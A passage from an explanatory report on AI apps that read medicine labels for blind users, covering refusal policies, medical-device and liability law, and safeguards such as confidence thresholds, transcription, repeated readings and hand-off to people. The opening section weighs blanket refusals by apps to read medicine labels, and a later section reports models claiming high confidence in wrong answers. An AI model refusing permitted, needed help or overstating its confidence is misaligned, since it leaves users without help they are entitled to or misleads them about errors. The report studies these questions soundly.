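1% × s + 15% × (1 − s) < 5%

which requires s to be more than about 71%. If only half the users found a reader, the error rate after the refusal would be 8%, higher than with the app. With an app that is wrong 2% of the time, at least 93% would have to find one. The case for refusal therefore weakens as models improve, unless human help also becomes easier to get.

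This calculation assumes that everyone takes the medicine anyway. Some people would skip the dose, which may be harmless for a vitamin but dangerous for insulin. The calculation also treats all errors alike, although people may find it harder to notice when an app gives a wrong but plausible strength than when they make a mistake by touch.

Be My Eyes' terms treat allergens and medicines alike, but the case for refusal is stronger for allergens. Someone who can't find out whether a chocolate bar contains hazelnuts can usually eat something else, which is inconvenient but safe. Many medicines have no safe fallback, so refusing to read a bottle of heart tablets takes away much more than refusing to declare a food free of an allergen.

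A user who is refused by one app may also just switch to another. Someone who gets no answer from Be My AI can send the same photo to a general chatbot within a minute, and will probably hear the dose without a disclaimer. The refusals in the diary study were also inconsistent, and people learn from this to rephrase the question or try again rather than look for help.

Bans on using an app to read medicine labels may hide errors. A user who misreads a dose this way has broken the app's terms and could lose access by reporting the mistake. If users don't report these mistakes, the company has less information about how often they happen.

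On balance, the evidence doesn't support a blanket refusal to read medicine labels, mainly because nobody has measured what people would do without the app. It doesn't support giving answers without caveats either. A refusal that immediately connected the user to a qualified person, free and at any hour, would mostly resolve the objection about access, but not the one about privacy.

### Intended use and medical-device law

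Whether an app counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Under Article 2 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for one of several medical purposes, including compensation for a disability. That probably explains why Microsoft describes Seeing AI as a class I (lowest-risk) device, even though the company says the app doesn't treat or manage any condition.

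The regulation bases a device's intended purpose on the label, the instructions, promotional or sales material, including a store listing, and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. Article 7 forbids manufacturers to suggest uses outside the purpose for which they assessed the device. A company would risk breaking this rule if its instructions excluded reading doses but it advertised the app for reading pill bottles.

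Advertising an app for reading doses might also move it into a higher class. Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs in class IIa or above, where an outside body must assess it. Makers of ordinary class I software can generally certify it themselves. Misreading a strength can change a patient's treatment, which favours the stricter class. The manufacturer could reply that the doctor has already made the decision and the app only reads it out. It isn't clear which argument a regulator would accept.

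Microsoft states in the manual that clinical evaluation has shown Seeing AI to be safe and effective "for use as intended". The intended use excludes situations where the user could be harmed, so this assurance provides no evidence about reading doses. The app's device status does give EU users a formal way to report injuries. Microsoft tells them to report any serious incident to the company and to the authority in their country, and these reports could fill part of the gap in injury records. But a patient hurt by a misread dose would be reporting a use that Microsoft had advised against.

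American law also starts from intended use. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. Under federal rules (21 CFR 801.4), regulators can infer that intent from a company's claims, its advertising and the circumstances of sale. A disclaimer helps the company, but regulators can still infer intent from the other evidence.

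Under FDA's guidance on device software, an app that turns a phone into an ordinary magnifying glass isn't a device, but a low-vision magnifier intended for patients with impaired sight is. Be My Eyes resembles the ordinary magnifying glass in listing its app under "Lifestyle" and forbidding medical use, but only blind and low-vision people may register to use Be My AI, which makes it more like the low-vision magnifier. FDA treats low-vision magnifiers as low-risk devices, so classifying a reading app the same way would not by itself require a trial on medicine labels.

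In both places, a company takes on more regulatory risk by promising that its app reads doses accurately than by forbidding people to use it for medicines. Companies therefore have a reason to forbid this use instead of measuring the error rate, even if they know that people read their medicine labels with the app anyway.

### Who would be liable for a misread dose

The 2026 terms require Be My AI users to waive all legal claims over its output "in every jurisdiction around the world". They also cap the company's liability at $10,000, which might not cover a hospital stay in the United States. Disputes go to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. Aira's 2021 terms cap liability at what the user paid in the previous 12 months, which would be nothing for someone who used only a free service.

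Companies can't always enforce such clauses, and Be My Eyes acknowledges that some places may not allow all its limits on liability. California law governs its terms, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or violations of the law. It is less clear whether a company can exempt itself from responsibility for ordinary negligence, particularly when the service is free. An injured user might instead argue that the app was a defective product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, sellers can't use disclaimers to defeat a valid product claim for personal injury. Courts have not settled whether an app counts as a product.

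The warning could help either the company or the user in a dispute. The company could point out that it had plainly told the user not to read a dose with the app. The user could answer that the company also wrote advice for people who ignore that instruction, so it knew people would ignore it and should have designed the app accordingly.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will give European consumers a stronger claim over products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when it's free, and doesn't let companies exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use in deciding whether a product is defective. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. An injured user would still have to show that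 the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult without the photograph and the app's answer. Be My Eyes deletes both after 30 days unless the user saves them.

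## Designs that catch or prevent misreadings

A warning attached to every answer can't help a user tell which answers are wrong, so designers can build safeguards that respond to the particular photograph or answer. Some help the user take a better photograph or stop the model from reading a bad one, and others check the answer before the user acts on it.

### Guidance while the user aims

Software can check the live camera image, find the edges of the object or text, and tell the user how to move. Seeing AI and Be My AI both offer guidance on taking photos, according to Garg and colleagues, but blind people still find it hard to detect and fix problems. Some know that an object is badly framed but don't know how to fix it. Better camera guidance was also among the main requests in interviews by Alharbi and colleagues.

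Two participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted instructions they could follow without sight. If a receipt is upside down, for example, the app could tell the user to keep the phone still and turn the receipt. The researchers suggest that someone reading a can should turn it slowly clockwise until the app plays a sound. The same sound might work for a pill bottle if it played whenever a complete column of text came into view.

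A model that tells a user to move the camera has to get the direction right. *Right this way* (2024) tested whether vision-language models could tell blind users which way to move the camera when a photo didn't show enough to answer their question. Without special training, the models, which are now old, generally failed. Several tended not to recognise that the picture needed reframing. In one set of results, when the advice was "left", the correct answer was "right" at least as often as "left". A user who follows wrong advice may move the label further out of the picture.

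Specific feedback also helps users judge whether the photo or the model caused an error. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* links people's habit of blaming themselves for errors to a lack of such feedback. A user who hears "the left edge of the label is outside the picture" knows that the photo was at fault, and has some reason to suspect the model when a well-framed photo produces an odd answer.

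### Refusing a photograph that is too poor

Be My AI is supposed to prompt the user to take another picture if the first is out of focus, off centre or missing the information they need. In low light it turns on the phone's flash, according to the Be My Eyes help page. The flash helps in a dark room but can cause glare.

Any rule for refusing needs a threshold, and two quantities describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of questions that the app answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose an app receives 1,000 questions about labels and gives each of its answers a confidence score. These figures are invented:

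| Minimum confidence | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| Moderate | 800 | 16 | 80% | 2% |
| High | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1% |

The high threshold withholds 45 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 455 right ones. Raising it from moderate to high withholds 11 more wrong answers and 289 more right ones. That may be worthwhile for warfarin but not for a tin of soup, so a single threshold for every object makes little sense. If the score is unrelated to accuracy, and wrong answers score as high as right ones, a stricter threshold lowers coverage without reducing the risk.

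An app could measure the height of the letters before it answers. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) collected 8,398 blurred or low-resolution images of text from 1,699 real video sequences and looked for the resolution at which current VLMs begin to fail. They also trained a model on such images, and it did better than much larger models on text of 20 pixels or less. That range would include the 1 mm digits of a medicine's strength once an app has shrunk the photo. But the model partly relies on context to work out illegible text. While this works well for a blurred shop sign, it is dangerous for a blurred strength because "200 mg" fits the surrounding words as well as "100 mg" does.

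### Transcribing before answering

An app can also transcribe all the text in the photo first, then find the line that answers the question and read it word for word. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which language models given an OCR transcript did significantly better than VLMs given only the image. Software can also compare the answer with the transcript.

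Current assistants don't reliably work this way. The app in the diary study sometimes read labels in full and sometimes summarised them, with no clear pattern, and participants were dissatisfied with text reading more often than with most other uses. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025), researchers instructed a model acting as a blind person's assistant to transcribe text verbatim if the user asked. Someone who doesn't ask may get a description in the model's own words. For medicines, a developer could make the app read the strength and directions exactly as printed and summarise only on request.

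A test on clean pages is a poor basis for choosing the software that produces the transcript. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both had a word error rate of 0.35% on clean pages. When the researchers scrambled some of the words, errors on the unchanged words around them rose 1.2-fold for Gemini and 6.3-fold for Qwen. They recommend traditional OCR or a carefully chosen vision-language model specialised in documents. One such model, MinerU2.5-Pro, lost at most 0.84 percentage points of accuracy on altered English text, hardly more than the OCR programs.

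Reading a 300-word panel aloud at 180 words a minute takes 100 seconds. Reading out only the relevant line is quicker, but the user may then miss a warning further down, so the app would at least have to tell them that the warning is there.

### A prescription reader that checks its own output

*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, November 2026) reports the most detailed test of several safeguards together. The app runs entirely on a phone, so the photo of the prescription never leaves it. OCR transcribes the sheet, and if the OCR program's average confidence is below 0.87, the app prompts the user to take a new photo. Otherwise, a very small language model, with 270 million parameters, extracts each medicine with its dose, frequency and duration. Fixed rules then remove or correct anything the transcript doesn't support. The app shows the remaining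 results as suggestions, which the user can turn into reminders or dismiss.

Jayaraman made 15 synthetic prescriptions, six typed and nine handwritten, and took 49 usable photographs of them. Counting each medicine once per photograph, there were 76 medicines to find. The app stored every photograph, and Jayaraman ran the same ones through each version of the software, so camera steadiness and lighting couldn't explain a difference between versions. In earlier tests with separate photographs, a better OCR program had seemed to make the results worse, but Jayaraman withdrew that claim when the comparison on identical photographs didn't support it.

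Without the rules or the confidence check, the software produced 45 unsafe outputs, meaning suggestions that named a medicine not on the prescription. Some were names of clinics or words from the printed form, and one was "ZolvaX", a made-up drug from the examples in the model's instructions. With both, it produced one, a garbled version of aceclofenac. Jayaraman credits the rules, which drop known non-medicines and keep a name only if it appears in the transcript on a line that looks like a prescription. The confidence check may also deserve some credit, since the run with 45 unsafe outputs lacked it too. The rules removed no correct medicine.

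But there were few correct medicines to remove, because the software found only six of the 76 (8%) and none of the 45 handwritten ones. It missed so many largely because a fault in the program that cropped each line of text made sloping handwriting come out blank.

One safeguard meant to correct invented numbers also introduced errors. It replaced the model's frequency and duration with values found within 50 characters of the drug's name in the transcript. On a sheet with two medicines, 50 characters can reach the next line. Atorvastatin once a day became twice a day because the rule picked up the directions for metformin, and five days of cetirizine became three. Across three variants of the software, the rule introduced seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines. It also repaired some numbers, so a developer who counted only the repairs would have kept it. With one larger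 language model, it corrected five values and introduced five errors.

In early November Jayaraman replaced most of the system. The new version cuts out lines of text at the correct angle. A vision-language model with two billion parameters then rereads the prescription lines from the photograph and extracts the medicines. The rule for numbers now searches only the drug's own line.

| | Old version | New version |
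|---|---|---|
| Medicines found | 6 of 76 (8%) | 51 of 76 (67%) |
| Typed | 6 of 31 | 31 of 31 |
| Handwritten | 0 of 45 | 20 of 45 |
| Unsafe outputs | 1 | 0 |
| Time per photograph | about 12 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Memory used | about 545 MB | about 1.9 GB |

After the rule was corrected, 3 of the 51 medicines still had a wrong frequency or duration, down from 12. The better cropping improved text reading the most, and the larger model improved medicine extraction the most. The user has to keep the app open for the whole minute, because each line took 55 to 217 seconds with the screen locked, instead of 8 to 13.

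The confidence check was badly designed because it averages over every character on the page, so one garbled drug line barely lowers the score if the rest is clean. Jayaraman used the old version's transcripts to compare three ways of deciding whether to accept a photograph. Coverage is the share of photographs accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted photographs whose transcript had no readable drug name.

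| Accept the photograph if | Coverage | Selective risk | Readable photographs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence is at least 0.87 | 73% | 42% | 22% |
| Average confidence is at least 0.91 | 41% | 0% | 26% |
| The software finds a prescription line | 69% | 21% | 0% |

Raising the threshold by 0.04 eliminated the risk but made the check refuse most photographs. Looking for the line that matters halved the risk and barely reduced coverage, although with so few documents the difference could be due to chance. The new version still uses the 0.87 threshold. It missed 25 of the 76 handwritten medicines, including 21 that were readable but appeared in photographs the check refused. With the check switched off, it found 72 of the 76 and still produced no unsafe output.

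These results show how particular safeguards fail, but not how well a blind person's phone would read a prescription. Jayaraman wrote all the handwriting, took the photographs with one phone on a plain surface, and designed the new version after seeing where the old one had failed on the same 15 sheets. The study included no blind participants or curved bottles. It also didn't score strength, so a suggestion with the right drug, frequency and duration counted as correct even if it said 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

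The app's rules also suit sighted users better than blind ones. They favour leaving a medicine out over naming a wrong one, on the grounds that the user still has the paper prescription. A blind user can't check the paper and may not know that a medicine has been left out. The app would need to tell them how many prescription lines it found and which ones it couldn't read.

### Signals of uncertainty

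If a photograph passes the first checks, the app can also tell the user how likely the answer is to be correct, but finding a score worth reporting is a problem. Yao and colleagues compared ways for a VLM to withhold doubtful answers about text in images. The table covers one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a broad set of reading tasks called OCRBench v2. Coverage and selective risk are calculated from the paper's accuracy scores, and the risks are approximate because partly correct answers earned partial marks.

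| How the model decides whether to answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to answer "I don't know" if uncertain | 100% | 58% |
| Its own rating of the answer from 1 to 5 | 29% | 44% |
| Average probability of the tokens | 23% | 27% |
| Agreement among five answers | 16% | 13% |
| A probe of the model's internal state | 41% | 22% |

The instruction to admit doubt had no effect. Self-ratings did little better, and newer models seem to have the same weakness. In *VIALS* (2026), a test on life-science images, models rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Even for the best model, only 30% of the answers it rated 4 or 5 were correct. Those images are harder than most labels, but someone who hears "high confidence" would expect the answer to be right more often than that.

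Token probabilities have a fault similar to that of Jayaraman's confidence check. Yao and colleagues averaged them over the whole answer:

score = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

If nine tokens in a ten-token answer each have a probability of 99% and the token for the medicine's strength has only 67%, the overall score is still 95%. The high score hides the uncertainty about the strength, so an app for medicines should score the strength and the directions separately.

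The probe is a small classifier trained to detect likely wrong answers from the model's internal activity. It was right about whether to answer in about 75% of cases, averaged over four sets of test questions, which was the best result for this model. Probes also still worked when the researchers had covered or blurred text. They often did much worse on sets of questions they had not been trained on, so a probe for medicine labels would probably need training on medicine labels. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

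Blind people disagree about whether they want confidence ratings on AI answers. Some of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees thought ratings would save time, since they could ignore a low-rated answer straight away. Others expected the extra information to interrupt what they were doing. Commercial apps had no such ratings when that study came out in 2024, and Garg and colleagues found in 2026 that most platforms still did little to help users understand errors.

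Wording can mislead as well. Chen and colleagues asked 15 blind and low-vision people to find unreliable claims in image descriptions. When given a single description, some took phrases like "appears to be" as a sign that it was unreliable. One participant judged the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no such phrases, although it was among those with the most factual errors. If an app hedges only some of its doubtful answers, users may trust the others more than they should. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) notes that users might also rely too heavily on the quality scores it attaches to VLMs' explanations. The study tested the scores with people recruited online and left extensive testing with blind people to later work.

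### Comparing several readings

Another way to find doubtful answers is to read the label more than once. Suppose two readings are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of cases.

Exactly one of the two readings is wrong 9.5% of the time, so they disagree at least that often. An app that answered only when both agreed would answer about 90% of the time, and fewer than 0.3% of its answers would be wrong.

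Two readings of the same blurred photograph aren't independent, however. Suppose that one photograph in ten is badly blurred, and that the app misreads 41% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%. But now both readings are wrong in

0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.017, or 1.7% of cases,

nearly seven times as often. Two wrong readings can differ, which would reveal the problem, but a strength has few plausible values, so they will often match. A model that always picks the most likely token is worse still, because it repeats its first answer exactly and the second reading adds nothing. In Yao and colleagues' test, accepting only answers that agreed closely across five attempts still left 13% of them wrong.

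Taking a second photograph helps more than having the AI reread the first, especially if the user changes the angle or the light. Using a different model helps somewhat, since it may fail on different pictures. But it can't read a digit that is missing from the photograph, and it has probably also learned which strength is more common, so it may make the same wrong guess.

Chen and colleagues tested how blind people use such comparisons. Their prototype collected nine descriptions of each picture, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Participants had up to four minutes for each of nine pictures, one of which showed a medicine. For each picture, they got either one description, all nine, or a merged description with the alternatives side by side and a summary of agreements and disagreements.

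| | One description | List of nine | Merged version and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correctly flagged as wrong or speculative, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The 4.9-fold improvement that Chen and colleagues report is in the number of claims flagged. Nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one, and the study doesn't give the share of errors that participants caught. Still, the effect was large, and false alarms stayed a small part of the total.

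With the merged version, participants relied almost entirely on disagreement between the models, which accounted for 94% of the claims they flagged. They could therefore miss errors that all the models shared. They also suspected true details that only one model had mentioned. This would be a problem for a label, where only one model might report "may contain peanuts". If only one reading includes a warning, an app should treat it as a reason to check and never as a probable mistake.

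Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred some form of comparison over a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. Thirteen said the full list was too much to listen to. For a medicine, an app could keep the comparison short: "Two readings gave 100 mg and one gave 200 mg. Please take another photo." Making nine requests for each picture also costs the developer more than making one.

### Barcodes and drug databases

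Scanning a barcode avoids reading the print. The last digit of a standard retail barcode is calculated from the others, so a scanner can reject a code in which it has misread any single digit, a check that a printed strength lacks. Makers normally give each strength its own barcode, so a scan could distinguish the 100 mg box from the 200 mg one even though they feel identical. Lookout scans barcodes on food, and Seeing AI has added label information for some health products.

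A barcode identifies the manufacturer's product, so it can't provide a doctor's directions for a particular patient. A bottle that the pharmacist filled may have no manufacturer's barcode, and a pharmacy sticker may cover the one on a carton. The barcode database can also be out of date, which matters most for allergens. Barcodes are therefore best for confirming the drug and its strength, and an accessible label from the pharmacy is the better source for directions.

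An app can also check a VLM's reading against a drug database. If a drug comes only in 100 mg and 200 mg tablets, the app can reject a reading of 700 mg, but it will accept a reading of 200 mg for a box labelled 100 mg. The check therefore catches the kind of error typical of OCR but misses the kind typical of a VLM.

Jayaraman's rules at first accepted a drug name only if the model's answer exactly matched the OCR transcript. They rejected the correctly spelled "Nitrofurantoin" because the OCR had produced "Nitrofurantonin". Looser matching recovered that name but also let through the garbled "CETI R121 NE". A list of real drug names would help to tell these two cases apart, though it couldn't catch a misreading that is the name of another real drug. Jayaraman didn't test such a list, but RxLens, a cloud system for ordering medicines from a scanned prescription, matches what it reads against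 a product catalogue.

### Handing the question to a person

Users who doubt an answer from Be My AI can call a volunteer from the chat, and Aira lets users ask an interpreter to check an answer. On iPhones, Be My AI may also suggest a call when a picture is too dark or poor to use. A person on live video can ask to see another side of the box and so find information that a single photograph doesn't show.

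A call button helps only if the user suspects an error, and blind people in Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment missed about half of the errors. An app could suggest a call whenever its confidence in the strength or directions is too low. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, if people answer the questions the app refuses and get 1% of them wrong, the moderate threshold would send them 200 questions and leave 18 errors, compared with 50 when the app answers everything. The high threshold would send 500 and leave 10. Most of the benefit comes from the first 200 calls, which is useful where trained interpreters are scarce.

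The calculation assumes that people accept the call. People who used AI to keep a diagnosis private may decline, and then have no reading of the label. Offering a choice of a relative, a pharmacist or a volunteer would help some of them.

### Nine behaviours for an assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviours that a VLM should learn in order to assist blind people. They based these on the diary study and earlier research into how human interpreters work. The examples in the table apply each behaviour to a medicine or a similar package.

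| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral, factual language | "A white box of tablets", with no comment on its appearance |
| Agreed ways of communicating | Asking once whether the user prefers short or long answers |
| Working towards the user's goal | Asking whether the user wants the strength or the directions |
| Guidance on the photograph | "Turn the box over; this side has only the name" |
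| Complete information, with caveats | Mentioning a warning that is only partly legible |
| Awareness of the user's situation | Switching to voice control when the user's hands are full |
| Protection of privacy | Pointing out that the patient's name is in the picture |
| Open uncertainty | "I can read the name, but the strength is blurred" |
| Handing over | Referring a question about combining drugs to a pharmacist |

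Two of these are in tension. Complete information means giving a best guess with a caveat instead of leaving out an uncertain detail. That suits a participant who complained that the app wouldn't even estimate someone's eye colour, but a careful app should withhold a guess at a medicine's strength. In the researchers' example of a chocolate cake, the assistant tells the user to check the label for allergens such as nuts, which sends a blind person back to the print they couldn't read. Their example for uncertainty works better because it suggests judging whether fruit is ripe by its softness and smell. A useful caveat has to name a check that the user can carry out. For two identical boxes, that means scanning a barcode, using a talking label or asking a person.

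Developers could teach these behaviours through training examples, write them into the instructions that an app sends to a model, or let users adjust them in the settings. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues haven't yet tested any of the three. Written instructions take the least work, but Yao and colleagues' results suggest that they may not be enough to make a model admit uncertainty, which is the behaviour that matters most with medicines. When told to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, their small models mostly still answered.
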